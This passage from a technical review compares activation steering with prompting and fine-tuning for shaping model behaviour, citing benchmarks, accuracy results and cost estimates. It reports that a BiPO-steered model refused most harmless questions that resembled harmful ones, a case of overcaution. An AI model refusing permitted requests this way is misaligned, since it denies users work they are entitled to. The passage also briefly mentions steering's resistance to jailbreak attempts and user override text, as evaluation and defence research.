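Prompting led only on the larger model. It matched LoReFT on the 2B model, but on the 9B model its score rose by half while the other methods' scores changed little. Larger models may follow instructions better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

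In AxBench, interventions with more trained parameters did better than a single vector computed by subtraction. This doesn't show that changing activations is inherently weaker than changing weights, because LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as a fine-tuning method, changes activations and leaves the weights frozen.

ReFT-r1 came closest to fine-tuning among the methods that use a single vector. It trains one vector both to detect the concept in the model's activations and to add it. During training, the strength of the addition depends on how strongly the vector detects the concept. At the earlier of the two layers in each model, ReFT-r1 roughly matched LoRA, scoring 0.633 against LoRA's 0.637 on the 2B model and 0.630 against 0.602 on the 9B model. At the later layers, it scored well below LoRA.

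The last row is harder to interpret, because a vector trained only to make the example answers more probable came last, although trained vectors had worked well in other studies. The training settings may partly explain this. Wu and colleagues chose them for their steering methods by how well each method detected concepts, which turned out to be a poor guide to how well it steered. A linear probe ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time, about as often as the difference in means did, but scored only 0.098 as a steering vector.

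Steering saved no data in this test. All the trained methods drew on the same set of examples, and fine-tuning used half as many of them as the difference-in-means method. The 144 examples cost less than a cent, so using fewer would have saved little money. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on sets of 6 to 144 examples for ten concepts and found that its scores levelled off beyond a certain size, so fewer examples might have been enough.

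### What AxBench leaves open

The two Gemma models are small and date from 2024. The automatically generated concept descriptions are another weakness, because they tend to capture particular words and miss abstract ideas. Making a model honest is also a different problem from controlling how often it mentions rental services.

GPT-4o mini wrote the training answers and the prompts, and it also graded the results. This could favour prompting and fine-tuning if it gives higher grades to answers that resemble its own writing. At least one answer has puzzling grades. Wu and colleagues print an answer about picnics and laughter as an example of steering so strong that the model ignored a question about natural selection. The printed ratings are 0 for the cheerful concept and 2 for relevance, roughly the reverse of what the answer deserves. The example before it has the same ratings, so this may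 be a copying error.

AxBench favours steering in one respect, because it requires the concept in every answer. A fixed vector is better suited to that than to correcting claims only when they are false.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench undersold sparse autoencoders because the descriptions of their features were poor. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". Their procedure works as follows:

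1. The model reads the posts, and a program records the share of tokens in each post on which each feature is active.
2. For each feature and tag, the program checks how well a high share predicts the tag. It counts both posts where the feature is active without the tag and posts with the tag where the feature is silent.
3. It discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seem to have little influence on the model's output.
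4. It keeps the 50 best matches from each forum and steers the model with those features.

On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA. Random features with their original Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the better matching probably accounts for most of the improvement. The results still don't support the paper's subtitle, which claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose with the simpler tags. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the new tags, so they compared the best features on easy concepts with LoRA's score on harder ones.

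Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose a strength for each concept. If Wu and colleagues are right, setting the strength separately for each feature can't explain the improvement.

In their reply, Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were clearly about the requested topic, or close to it, but still received 0 for the concept, which is another reason to check the judge. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher grades than GPT-4o mini, but the trial didn't show that the judge favours one method over another. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

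### Where steering came out ahead

The claim that steering makes better use of a small dataset goes back to experiments with Llama 2 in 2023. Panickssery and colleagues reported that contrastive vectors generalised better than fine-tuning, and that adding a vector to a fine-tuned model changed its behaviour further. The difference in generalisation might have been smaller if the fine-tuning settings had been optimised.

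Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, automated the search for contrast pairs by using the model's own mistakes. In one version, the model answers a set of multiple-choice questions, and the program pairs each wrong answer it chose with the correct one. If the example assistant had endorsed Sydney, the pair would be the user's question followed by "Canberra" in one case and "Sydney" in the other. The program then computes the difference in means from these pairs and tests different layers and strengths on separate questions.

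The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and 18 tasks. The versions of the steering vectors that learn from mistakes raised accuracy by up to 10.1 percentage points on questions about social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement, and 34.8 on a group of two tests, TruthfulQA and a sycophancy test. They had no consistent effect on science questions or law-school admission tests. The vectors thus changed which answer a model preferred much more reliably than they improved its knowledge or reasoning.

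Steering's advantage over prompting was less clear. Few-shot prompting did about as well as steering overall when the prompt included ten questions the model had got wrong, along with their correct answers. Combining the two worked better than prompting alone, adding 16 to 18 points on TruthfulQA and sycophancy, so a developer who already has a good prompt may still gain from a steering vector.

Cui and Chen also report that steering beat supervised fine-tuning on TruthfulQA. Steering raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, by 22% on average, compared with 9% for fine-tuning. Steering the fine-tuned model gave about the same accuracy as steering the original. However, Cui and Chen tested only one fine-tuned model, which other people had published online, and didn't train or tune any alternatives, so the experiment doesn't show that steering beats fine-tuning in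 general.

### Steering without distracting the model

The most direct comparison with LoRA on truthfulness comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*. Their method adds a vector inside the attention heads. Each head compares a query vector $q$ for the current token with a key vector $k_j$ for each earlier token $j$, and the scores determine how much attention each token receives. If $r$ is the steering vector, $\lambda$ its strength and $d$ the number of entries in a query, the score becomes

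$$\frac{(q+\lambda r)\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The last term can draw attention away from the words that matter. Suppose a head's only inputs are "Sydney", with key (1, 0), and "the", with key (0, 0), and its query is (2, 1). If we leave out the division by $\sqrt d$, the scores are 2 and 0, so "Sydney" receives 88% of the attention. Adding the vector (−2, 1) changes the query to (0, 2), so both scores become 0 and "Sydney" receives only 50%.

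Luo and colleagues measured this effect on ordinary tasks and found that steering often moved attention from a few important tokens to the many unimportant ones. Their remedy, SKOP, collects the differences between the keys of important and unimportant tokens and removes the steering vector's components along the main directions of those differences. In the example, the difference is (1, 0), so the vector shrinks to (0, 1) and "Sydney" keeps its 88%. The remaining vector can still shift attention between tokens whose keys differ in the second entry. SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads where the problem is worst.

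The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. Truthfulness is the TruthfulQA score that combines truth and informativeness. General ability is the average score on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics, across the runs for truthfulness and three other behaviours.

| Method | Llama: truthfulness | Llama: general ability | Gemma: truthfulness | Gemma: general ability |
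|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.1 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 20.3 | 79.3 | 21.7 |
| Query steering without correction | 66.1 | 26.6 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 50.0 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the truthfulness gained by query steering and most of the model's general ability. It beat LoRA on both measures, and on TruthfulQA it did so at every training-set size Luo and colleagues tried. On a two-option version of the test that needs no judge, Llama scored 84.2% with SKOP, 75.0% with LoRA and 72.0% with neither. For Gemma, the gap between SKOP and LoRA was only 2.5 points.

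The LoRA result is a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues used one common configuration, with rank-16 adapters on only the query and key matrices, and say they did not compare their method exhaustively with fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had found that adapters on the attention layers learn much less well than adapters on the feed-forward layers. LoRA also cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 75.2% to 29.0%. A developer would normally reject such a run and try a lower learning rate or fewer steps.

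The comparison also puts the simpler steering methods at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues added the contrastive vectors at every layer, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used one layer at a time. Luo's group also chose each steering strength only for its effect on the target behaviour, without limiting side effects. Some of the collapse in general ability therefore comes from choices that a careful developer would avoid.

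SKOP needs extra data, though not labels for the target behaviour. By default it uses 4,000 ordinary examples to find which tokens the attention heads rely on, and 1,000 of them come from the same mathematics dataset as one of the tests. Using examples from a single field instead lowered Llama's general ability score to between 42.7 and 52.4, still far above the 26.6 for uncorrected steering.

### Why a vector works on some prompts and not on others

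Steering can improve a model's behaviour on average and still fail on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) builds on work by Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that steering often has little effect on particular inputs and sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. Some behaviours hardly responded at all. If a vector made the example assistant more accurate in 70 conversations and less accurate in 30, its average accuracy could still rise.

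Braun studied contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliably a steering vector will work.

The first is how well the contrast pairs agree. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference in activations, $d_i$, and the steering vector $v$:

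$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The agreement between the differences equals 1 if they all point the same way. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average, which is the steering vector, is (1, 0), and the agreement is 0.71. Two other pairs, with differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), give the same steering vector, but it describes each pair poorly, and the agreement is only 0.32. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours with higher agreement.

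The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of example. Separation is the gap between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, relative to the spread within each group. If the activations for agreeing and correcting overlap heavily along this direction, moving an activation along it may not turn agreement into correction.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Better prompts for the contrast pairs may not solve this. He compared seven types of prompt, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. The evidence covers one older model and one steering method, and it shows only that both predictors correlate with how well steering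 works. They are still useful because a developer can calculate them before generating any answers.

For the example assistant, the differences from pairs about capitals, medicine and the user's own poems might point in separate directions. If their directions agree only weakly, it may be better to use a vector for each topic or train the model instead.

### What strong steering damages

A developer can't fix weak steering effects simply by raising the strength. In AxBench, a higher strength made answers less relevant to the instruction with every steering method. At the earlier layers, the concept became more present in the answers at first, then less so as the text deteriorated. The best strength also varied from concept to concept.

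Cui and Chen found a similar drawback for the behaviour closest to the example. Accuracy on MMLU, the exam benchmark, hardly changed after steering for most of their tasks, but it fell by an average of 21 points after steering for sycophancy and 13 after steering for TruthfulQA. The program had chosen strengths of up to 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA because these gave the best accuracy on the target task. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points. Cui and Chen recommend a strength of about 1 and switching the vector off for other tasks. The large gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy therefore came partly from settings that a general assistant couldn't use all the time.

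Luo and colleagues' experiments help explain such losses. A model they steered towards seeking power often failed at mathematics problems because it overlooked numbers in the question. In one case it wrote that the problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did. Long texts made this worse. When Llama had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with uncorrected query steering and 88.2% with SKOP.

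Luo and colleagues also split the vectors for the most affected heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and applied each separately. The part it keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the loss in ability, while the part it removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss. At least for query steering, much of the loss can therefore be avoided while keeping most of the gain. They haven't extended the correction to vectors in the residual stream, which change queries, keys and everything else at once.

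### Why the comparisons disagree

The amount of data explains less of the difference between steering and fine-tuning than the argument for steering suggests. In AxBench, fine-tuning easily beat steering with only 72 examples per concept, while Cui and Chen used up to 2,400 questions per task. Steering may have an advantage with very small datasets, since contextual linear activation steering had its clearest lead over LoRA with ten example answers and had lost it at 100.

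The form of the data may matter more. AxBench's examples are full answers that show the model what to write, which suits fine-tuning. The studies that favour steering mostly used multiple-choice questions or short contrast pairs, which contain little text for a model to imitate during fine-tuning. This is consistent with Alex Turner's argument that subtraction can extract more from such data. The explanation is still a guess, because no experiment here varied only the form of the data.

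The behaviours also differ in what they require of the model. A model has to find new content and fit it to the question to mention rental equipment in an explanation of natural selection, and prompting is good at eliciting this. On TruthfulQA and the bias tests, the model often only has to prefer one answer over another, and a shift in one direction can be enough. The example assistant's task is partly of this second kind, but the assistant also has to tell true claims from false ones.

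The quality of the fine-tuning runs is the third difference, and it affects how far each result can be trusted.

| Comparison | Fine-tuning baseline | Tuning of the baseline | Tuning of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LoRA on one attention matrix in each of four layers | Learning rate, batch size and number of passes, on ten concepts | Strength for each concept |
| Luo and colleagues | LoRA on the query and key matrices in all layers | One standard configuration | Strength for each behaviour |
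| Cui and Chen | One published fine-tuned model | None | Layer and strength for each task |

Of the three studies, AxBench tuned its baseline the most, and it is the only one in which steering did worse. Its LoRA adapters covered only a small part of the model, so a stronger baseline would probably have widened the gap. In the other two studies, better fine-tuning could have reduced or reversed steering's lead.

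The evidence comparing steering with prompting is also incomplete. Luo and colleagues include no prompt among their baselines, and few-shot prompting was competitive with steering in Cui and Chen's tests. None of these studies used free-form conversations containing both true and false claims to compare a vector with a good instruction and a tuned LoRA run. A developer would need that comparison before choosing a vector for the example assistant.

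## What does each method cost once everything is counted?

A steering vector takes very little computing to make, but finding a layer and strength that work can take as much as training a LoRA adapter. For one narrow behaviour, computing is cheap with most methods, and people's time usually costs more. Once the model is in use, a short prompt adds so little computing that replacing it with steering saves almost nothing.

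### Choosing a strength and a layer

For each concept, AxBench tried 14 strengths on five instructions, which produced 70 answers. At up to 128 tokens each, the answers total at most 8,960 tokens, and generating that many with a model of 8 billion weights takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. One pass of full fine-tuning over the 72 example answers, at 128 tokens each, covers 9,216 tokens and takes $4.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Choosing the strength therefore takes about a third as much computing as one pass of full fine-tuning, or about half as much as one pass with LoRA. It also requires 210 grades, because Wu and colleagues' judge model gives each answer three.

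AxBench fixed the layers in advance. Developers who don't know the best layer have to search more widely, and they have to repeat the search because the best layer often differs between behaviours and models. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried five strengths at each of 22 layers, for a total of 110 steered runs per behaviour. They studied sycophancy and four other behaviours in three models with 8 or 9 billion weights.

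They also tested a shortcut that uses the separation measure from Braun's work on unreliable steering. For each layer, the program projects the training activations onto the steering direction and calculates

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two groups of examples and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4. The program already has these activations from computing the vector, so it can rank the layers without running the model again.

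Steering only at the three top-ranked layers took 15 runs instead of 110. On multiple-choice questions, this gave a median of 97% of the gain from the full search, and steering at a single layer gave 83%. For free-form answers, steering at three layers gave 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations. The shortcut did not help with sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering towards sycophancy at the top-ranked layers lowered the model's sycophancy score from 86% to 82%, while the full search found a layer that raised it to 88%. With 50 test questions, these changes amount to only one or two answers.

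*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) shortens the search by predicting from the first few tokens of an answer whether a steering strength will work. This came close to the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about half as many tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that each new model needs its own search over layers, but that the same range of strengths worked for several traits and a small test set was enough. Even so, trying five strengths at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B on the paper's 40 compassion prompts would produce 16,000 answers.

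### The cost of one behaviour

The table below estimates what it takes to make the example assistant correct false claims. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 8 billion weights, and every training text and test answer has 128 tokens.
- Supervised fine-tuning and the trained vector use 72 example answers. DPO and the computed vector use 72 pairs.
- Each training run makes five passes through its data, and the developer tries five settings, such as different learning rates.
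- RLHF uses 2,000 comparisons, because reward models trained on fewer did little better than guessing in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The developer trains the reward model in one pass, then does a single PPO run with 10,000 answers.
- Every candidate (a prompt, a vector with its settings, or a fine-tuned model) answers 32 test conversations, in which some users are right and others are wrong.

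The last three columns are in units of $10^{14}$ operations.

| Method | Candidates | Making them | Testing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Computed vector, three layers | 15 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Prompt search | 50 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Trained vector, layer 13 of 32 | 5 | 59 | 3 | 62 |
| Computed vector, 22 layers | 110 | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| SFT with LoRA | 5 | 74 | 3 | 77 |
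| SFT of all weights | 5 | 111 | 3 | 114 |
| DPO with LoRA | 5 | 221 | 3 | 224 |
| RLHF with PPO | 1 | 2,089 | 1 | 2,090 |

The figure for prompt search leaves out the model that writes the candidates. A soft prompt would take about as much as LoRA.

Steering with a full search takes about as much computing as LoRA, and with the shortcut it takes a sixth as much. But a developer who already knows a good learning rate can train and test one LoRA adapter with 15 units of computing, which nearly eliminates steering's advantage. The number of candidates therefore affects the total at least as much as the backward pass does. The table also slightly understates how long prompting and steering take relative to LoRA, because most of their operations go into generating text, which is slower than processing existing text.

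Every row except RLHF takes less computing than the earlier DPO run on 2,000 pairs, which cost less than a dollar. Grading the test answers can cost more than that. A full search for a steering vector produces 3,520 answers, while five LoRA candidates produce 160. At 8.3 cents per human label, the price in the hate-speech study, grading would cost \$292 for steering and \$13 for LoRA. Using a model at 0.1 cents per label would cost \$3.52 for steering and 16 cents for LoRA. Human comparisons for 72 training pairs would cost about \$390 at the earlier price of \$5.37 each, while a model could write short training examples for less than a cent in total.

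RLHF takes about 160 times as much computing as the shorter steering search, but RLHF shapes the whole assistant instead of one trait. A developer who wanted to replace RLHF with steering would need a separate search to find a vector for each trait. The vectors could also interfere with one another, and a hundred of them would form 4,950 pairs to check.

### What researchers measured

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering method that sorts activations into clusters and chooses a direction for each input. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reports that collecting the activations takes 5 GPU-minutes, however many settings the developer tries, while fine-tuning takes 20 GPU-minutes for each setting. The fine-tuning figure follows the 2023 timing by Panickssery and colleagues, so it isn't new evidence.

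Both figures exclude testing. Reproducing all the sweeps in the paper takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, at roughly 30 minutes per setting. Wang and colleagues point out that most of this time goes into generating test answers, which fine-tuning would also need. That is true for each setting, but the two methods may need different numbers of settings. The paper's search covered 45 settings for each version of the method on each model, with three options for the number of attention heads, three for the strength and five for the number of clusters. Testing all 45 takes 22.5 GPU-hours, so the 5 minutes of preparation add little. A developer could try 27 fine-tuning settings in the same time, at 50 minutes each for training and testing.

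*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called AUSteer, which changes at most 100 individual entries of the activations. It used up to 1,000 contrast pairs per task, although 300 to 500 worked about as well. Processing the pairs for all seven tasks took about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, or roughly two minutes per task, and needed no more memory than running the model. A quick search for good settings on 100 examples took about 5 minutes for one task. On five tasks, it gave an average accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 61.3% for a full search, so a developer can sometimes save most of the tuning time with little loss of accuracy.

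Training can make steering much slower to set up. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama 3 8B. FineSteer, which trains a small module to choose a steering vector for each question, took 113 seconds. BiPO, which trains a single vector on preference pairs, took 8,951 seconds on four GPUs. That is about 10 GPU-hours, or 30 times the fine-tuning figure used for IDEEA, although the data and hardware differ. The table's figure for a trained vector could therefore be far too low for a method like BiPO.

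Those experiments also show why a developer has to test more than the target behaviour. With BiPO, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99% of attempts to make it answer harmful requests. But it answered only 8.4% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, down from 92.8%, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87% to 16%. With FineSteer, it resisted 98% of the attacks, answered 90.6% of the harmless questions and scored 89% in mathematics. A final test of 1,000 answers, covering the target behaviour and other abilities, would add about 20 units to every row of the table. For a handwritten prompt or a short steering search, this test would take more computing than everything else combined.

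### What a prompt adds at run time

In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) argues that researchers often call steering cheap without comparing it with prompting. He calculates that a short instruction adds very little computation while a model generates an answer. His conclusion about computing is sound, but several of his numbers are wrong.

An instruction has a running cost because attention compares each new token with every earlier one. The model stores a key and a value for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If the instruction has $x$ tokens and the whole context has $C$, Wu gives its share of the operations for each new token as

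$$\frac{x\,(2d_k+d_v)}{C\,(2d_k+d_v)+4H^2}$$

Here $H$ is the width of the residual stream, and $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the sizes of a key and a value. Wu sets $H$ to 4,096 and both $d_k$ and $d_v$ to 64. But 64 looks like the size of a single attention head, and the heads in one layer of such a model usually have 4,096 entries in total. The term $4H^2$ also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights.

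A corrected estimate uses the earlier rule of two operations per weight. In each layer, attention needs about $4H$ operations for every earlier token: $2H$ to compare the query with the key and $2H$ to add up the values. With $L$ layers and $P$ weights, the instruction's share is

$$\frac{4HLx}{2P+4HLC}$$

The last column below uses this formula with 32 layers and 8 billion weights.

| Context (tokens) | Instruction (tokens) | Wu's table | Wu's formula | Corrected estimate |
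|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 50 | 0.20% | 0.014% | 0.16% |
| 512 | 400 | 1.56% | 0.11% | 1.3% |
| 4,096 | 50 | 0.03% | 0.014% | 0.14% |
| 4,096 | 400 | 0.24% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| 16,384 | 50 | 0.008% | 0.014% | 0.11% |
| 16,384 | 400 | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.85% |

Wu's text gives yet another figure, 0.0001%, for the share of the 50-token instruction in the longest context. The corrected estimate is about a thousand times larger, but still only 0.1%.

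Prompting does less well on memory. Every token takes the same amount of storage, so the instruction's share is $x/C$. In a context of 4,096 tokens, that is 1.2% for 50 tokens and 9.8% for 400, whereas Wu's closing summary gives both as below 0.06%. The formula also excludes the initial processing of the instruction. Adding 50 tokens to a 500-token conversation raises the number of operations by about 10%, but if all users get the same instruction, a server can process it once and reuse the stored keys and values.

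### What steering adds at run time

In theory, adding a fixed vector takes even less computation than a short prompt. By Wu's formula, it accounts for about 0.0002% of the operations for each token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) also measured negligible delays for fixed vectors in two Gemma models.

The delay can be larger in practice, depending on the method and the software. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B took 0.45 seconds per test item without steering, 0.46 with AUSteer and 0.50 with inference-time intervention, which shifts the output of selected attention heads. *EasySteer* (2025) adds steering to vLLM, a program for serving language models. It ran 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier steering tools and kept 81% to 91% of the normal output rate, even with several vectors at once. At that rate, a service would need 10% to 23% more processors to handle the same traffic,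 unless it could merge the vector into the model's biases.

Methods that compute a new vector for each text can take much more time. The method in *Beyond Steering Vector* took 1.39 to 1.52 times as long per generated token as the unsteered model, though its code had not been optimised for speed. HyperSteer, which generates vectors with a separate network, took more than three times as long to process the prompt but added no time per generated token. FineSteer took 40.43 milliseconds per token, compared with 40.38 for a rival steering method, but Weng and colleagues give no time for the unsteered model, so the total delay is unclear.

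A developer may still prefer steering for reasons other than its data and computing needs. Zhengxuan Wu notes that users can write text that overrides an instruction, and that steering vectors trained with RePS resisted such attacks when used to suppress a concept.

### Who can use each method

The next table lists the remaining costs for an 8-billion-weight model. The memory figures come from the earlier calculations and exclude stored activations.

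| Method | Memory to make it | Stored per behaviour | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | 16 GB, or none if a provider runs the model | Less than 2 KB for a short instruction | Sending text and reading answers |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | About 16 GB | 164 KB | Weights, and a way to input vectors |
| Computed vector | 16 GB | 8 KB | Reading and changing activations |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 16.4 GB | 44 MB | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
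| SFT of all weights | 128 GB | 16 GB | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| RLHF with PPO | 288 GB | 16 GB | Weights |

For many developers, access to a model determines which methods they can use, whatever those methods cost. Steering requires a model's activations, which commercial interfaces generally withhold, so it is mainly available to the company that owns a model and to people who run open ones. Fine-tuning is available to more people, since some providers let customers train models without seeing the weights. Researchers studying emergent misalignment trained GPT-4o this way.

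Open-source steering libraries such as steering-vectors do not yet support large models whose layers are split across several processors, according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026). The timings for IDEEA, AUSteer and FineSteer come from research on open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion weights. They don't show what steering would cost in a commercial service with many simultaneous users, where each conversation might need a different steering vector or strength.
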